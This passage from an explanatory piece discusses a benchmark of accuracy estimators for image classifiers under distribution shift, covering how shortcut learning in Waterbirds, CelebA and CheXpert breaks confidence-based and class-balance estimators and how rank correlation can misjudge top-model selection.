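Both estimators did poorly on Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, where ID accuracy is also a poor predictor. Two other estimators exceeded 0.7 on Camelyon17, but a team without labels could not have known which to trust. The comparison is only approximate because the models differ. On PACS, for example, Yu and colleagues trained each model on three styles and tested it on the fourth. Their 30 models for each target style combine only two architectures with three kinds of pretraining, so a high correlation may mostly reflect differences between these six groups.

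The benchmark also omits ID accuracy from its ten methods, so it can't show how much the unlabelled images add. On ImageNet-V2, agreement reached 0.996 and thresholded confidence 0.993. But Miller and colleagues had already found that ImageNet accuracy predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly, so the extra images can add little.

### When a shortcut misleads the estimators

The worst results came from Waterbirds, CelebA (photographs of faces) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). For these datasets, the target was a single group on which models tend to fail, such as blond men in CelebA. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, and Yu and colleagues suggest that models therefore label blond men as not blond with high confidence. Confidence then no longer falls when the model is wrong, so the assumption behind confidence-based estimators fails.

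COTT had correlations between −0.83 and −0.88 on the three datasets, so it ranked the models almost backwards. It relies on the mix of classes staying about the same, but every image in such a group has the same label. Suppose 75% of the ID images show landbirds and all the target images show waterbirds. A perfect model predicts no landbirds on the target images, far from the 75% in the ID labels. A model that mislabels 75% of the target images predicts the expected 75% landbirds and gets the better score.

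The other estimators can still work when the data has only one class. Yu and colleagues tested five of them, including thresholded confidence and agreement, on each PACS class separately, and their average correlation stayed between 0.64 and 0.79. The shortcut therefore seems to have caused much of the trouble on the three datasets.

### Choosing only the best model

A rank correlation over all models can also mislead about how well an estimator identifies the best ones. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the estimator MaNo, which uses the overall size of the model's outputs, had a rank correlation of only 0.417 on ImageNet-A (0.209 in the main results). Yet nine of the eleven models with the highest scores were among the eleven most accurate. Most of the 109 models did badly on ImageNet-A, and the ranking errors were mainly among those.

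On part of NICO++, a set of photographs with different backgrounds, thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.952 over all models but only 0.455 over the ten it ranked highest. Eight of those ten were in the actual top ten, so the estimator produced a good shortlist but was much less reliable for choosing from it. A team could compare the shortlisted models directly by labelling a few hundred target images.
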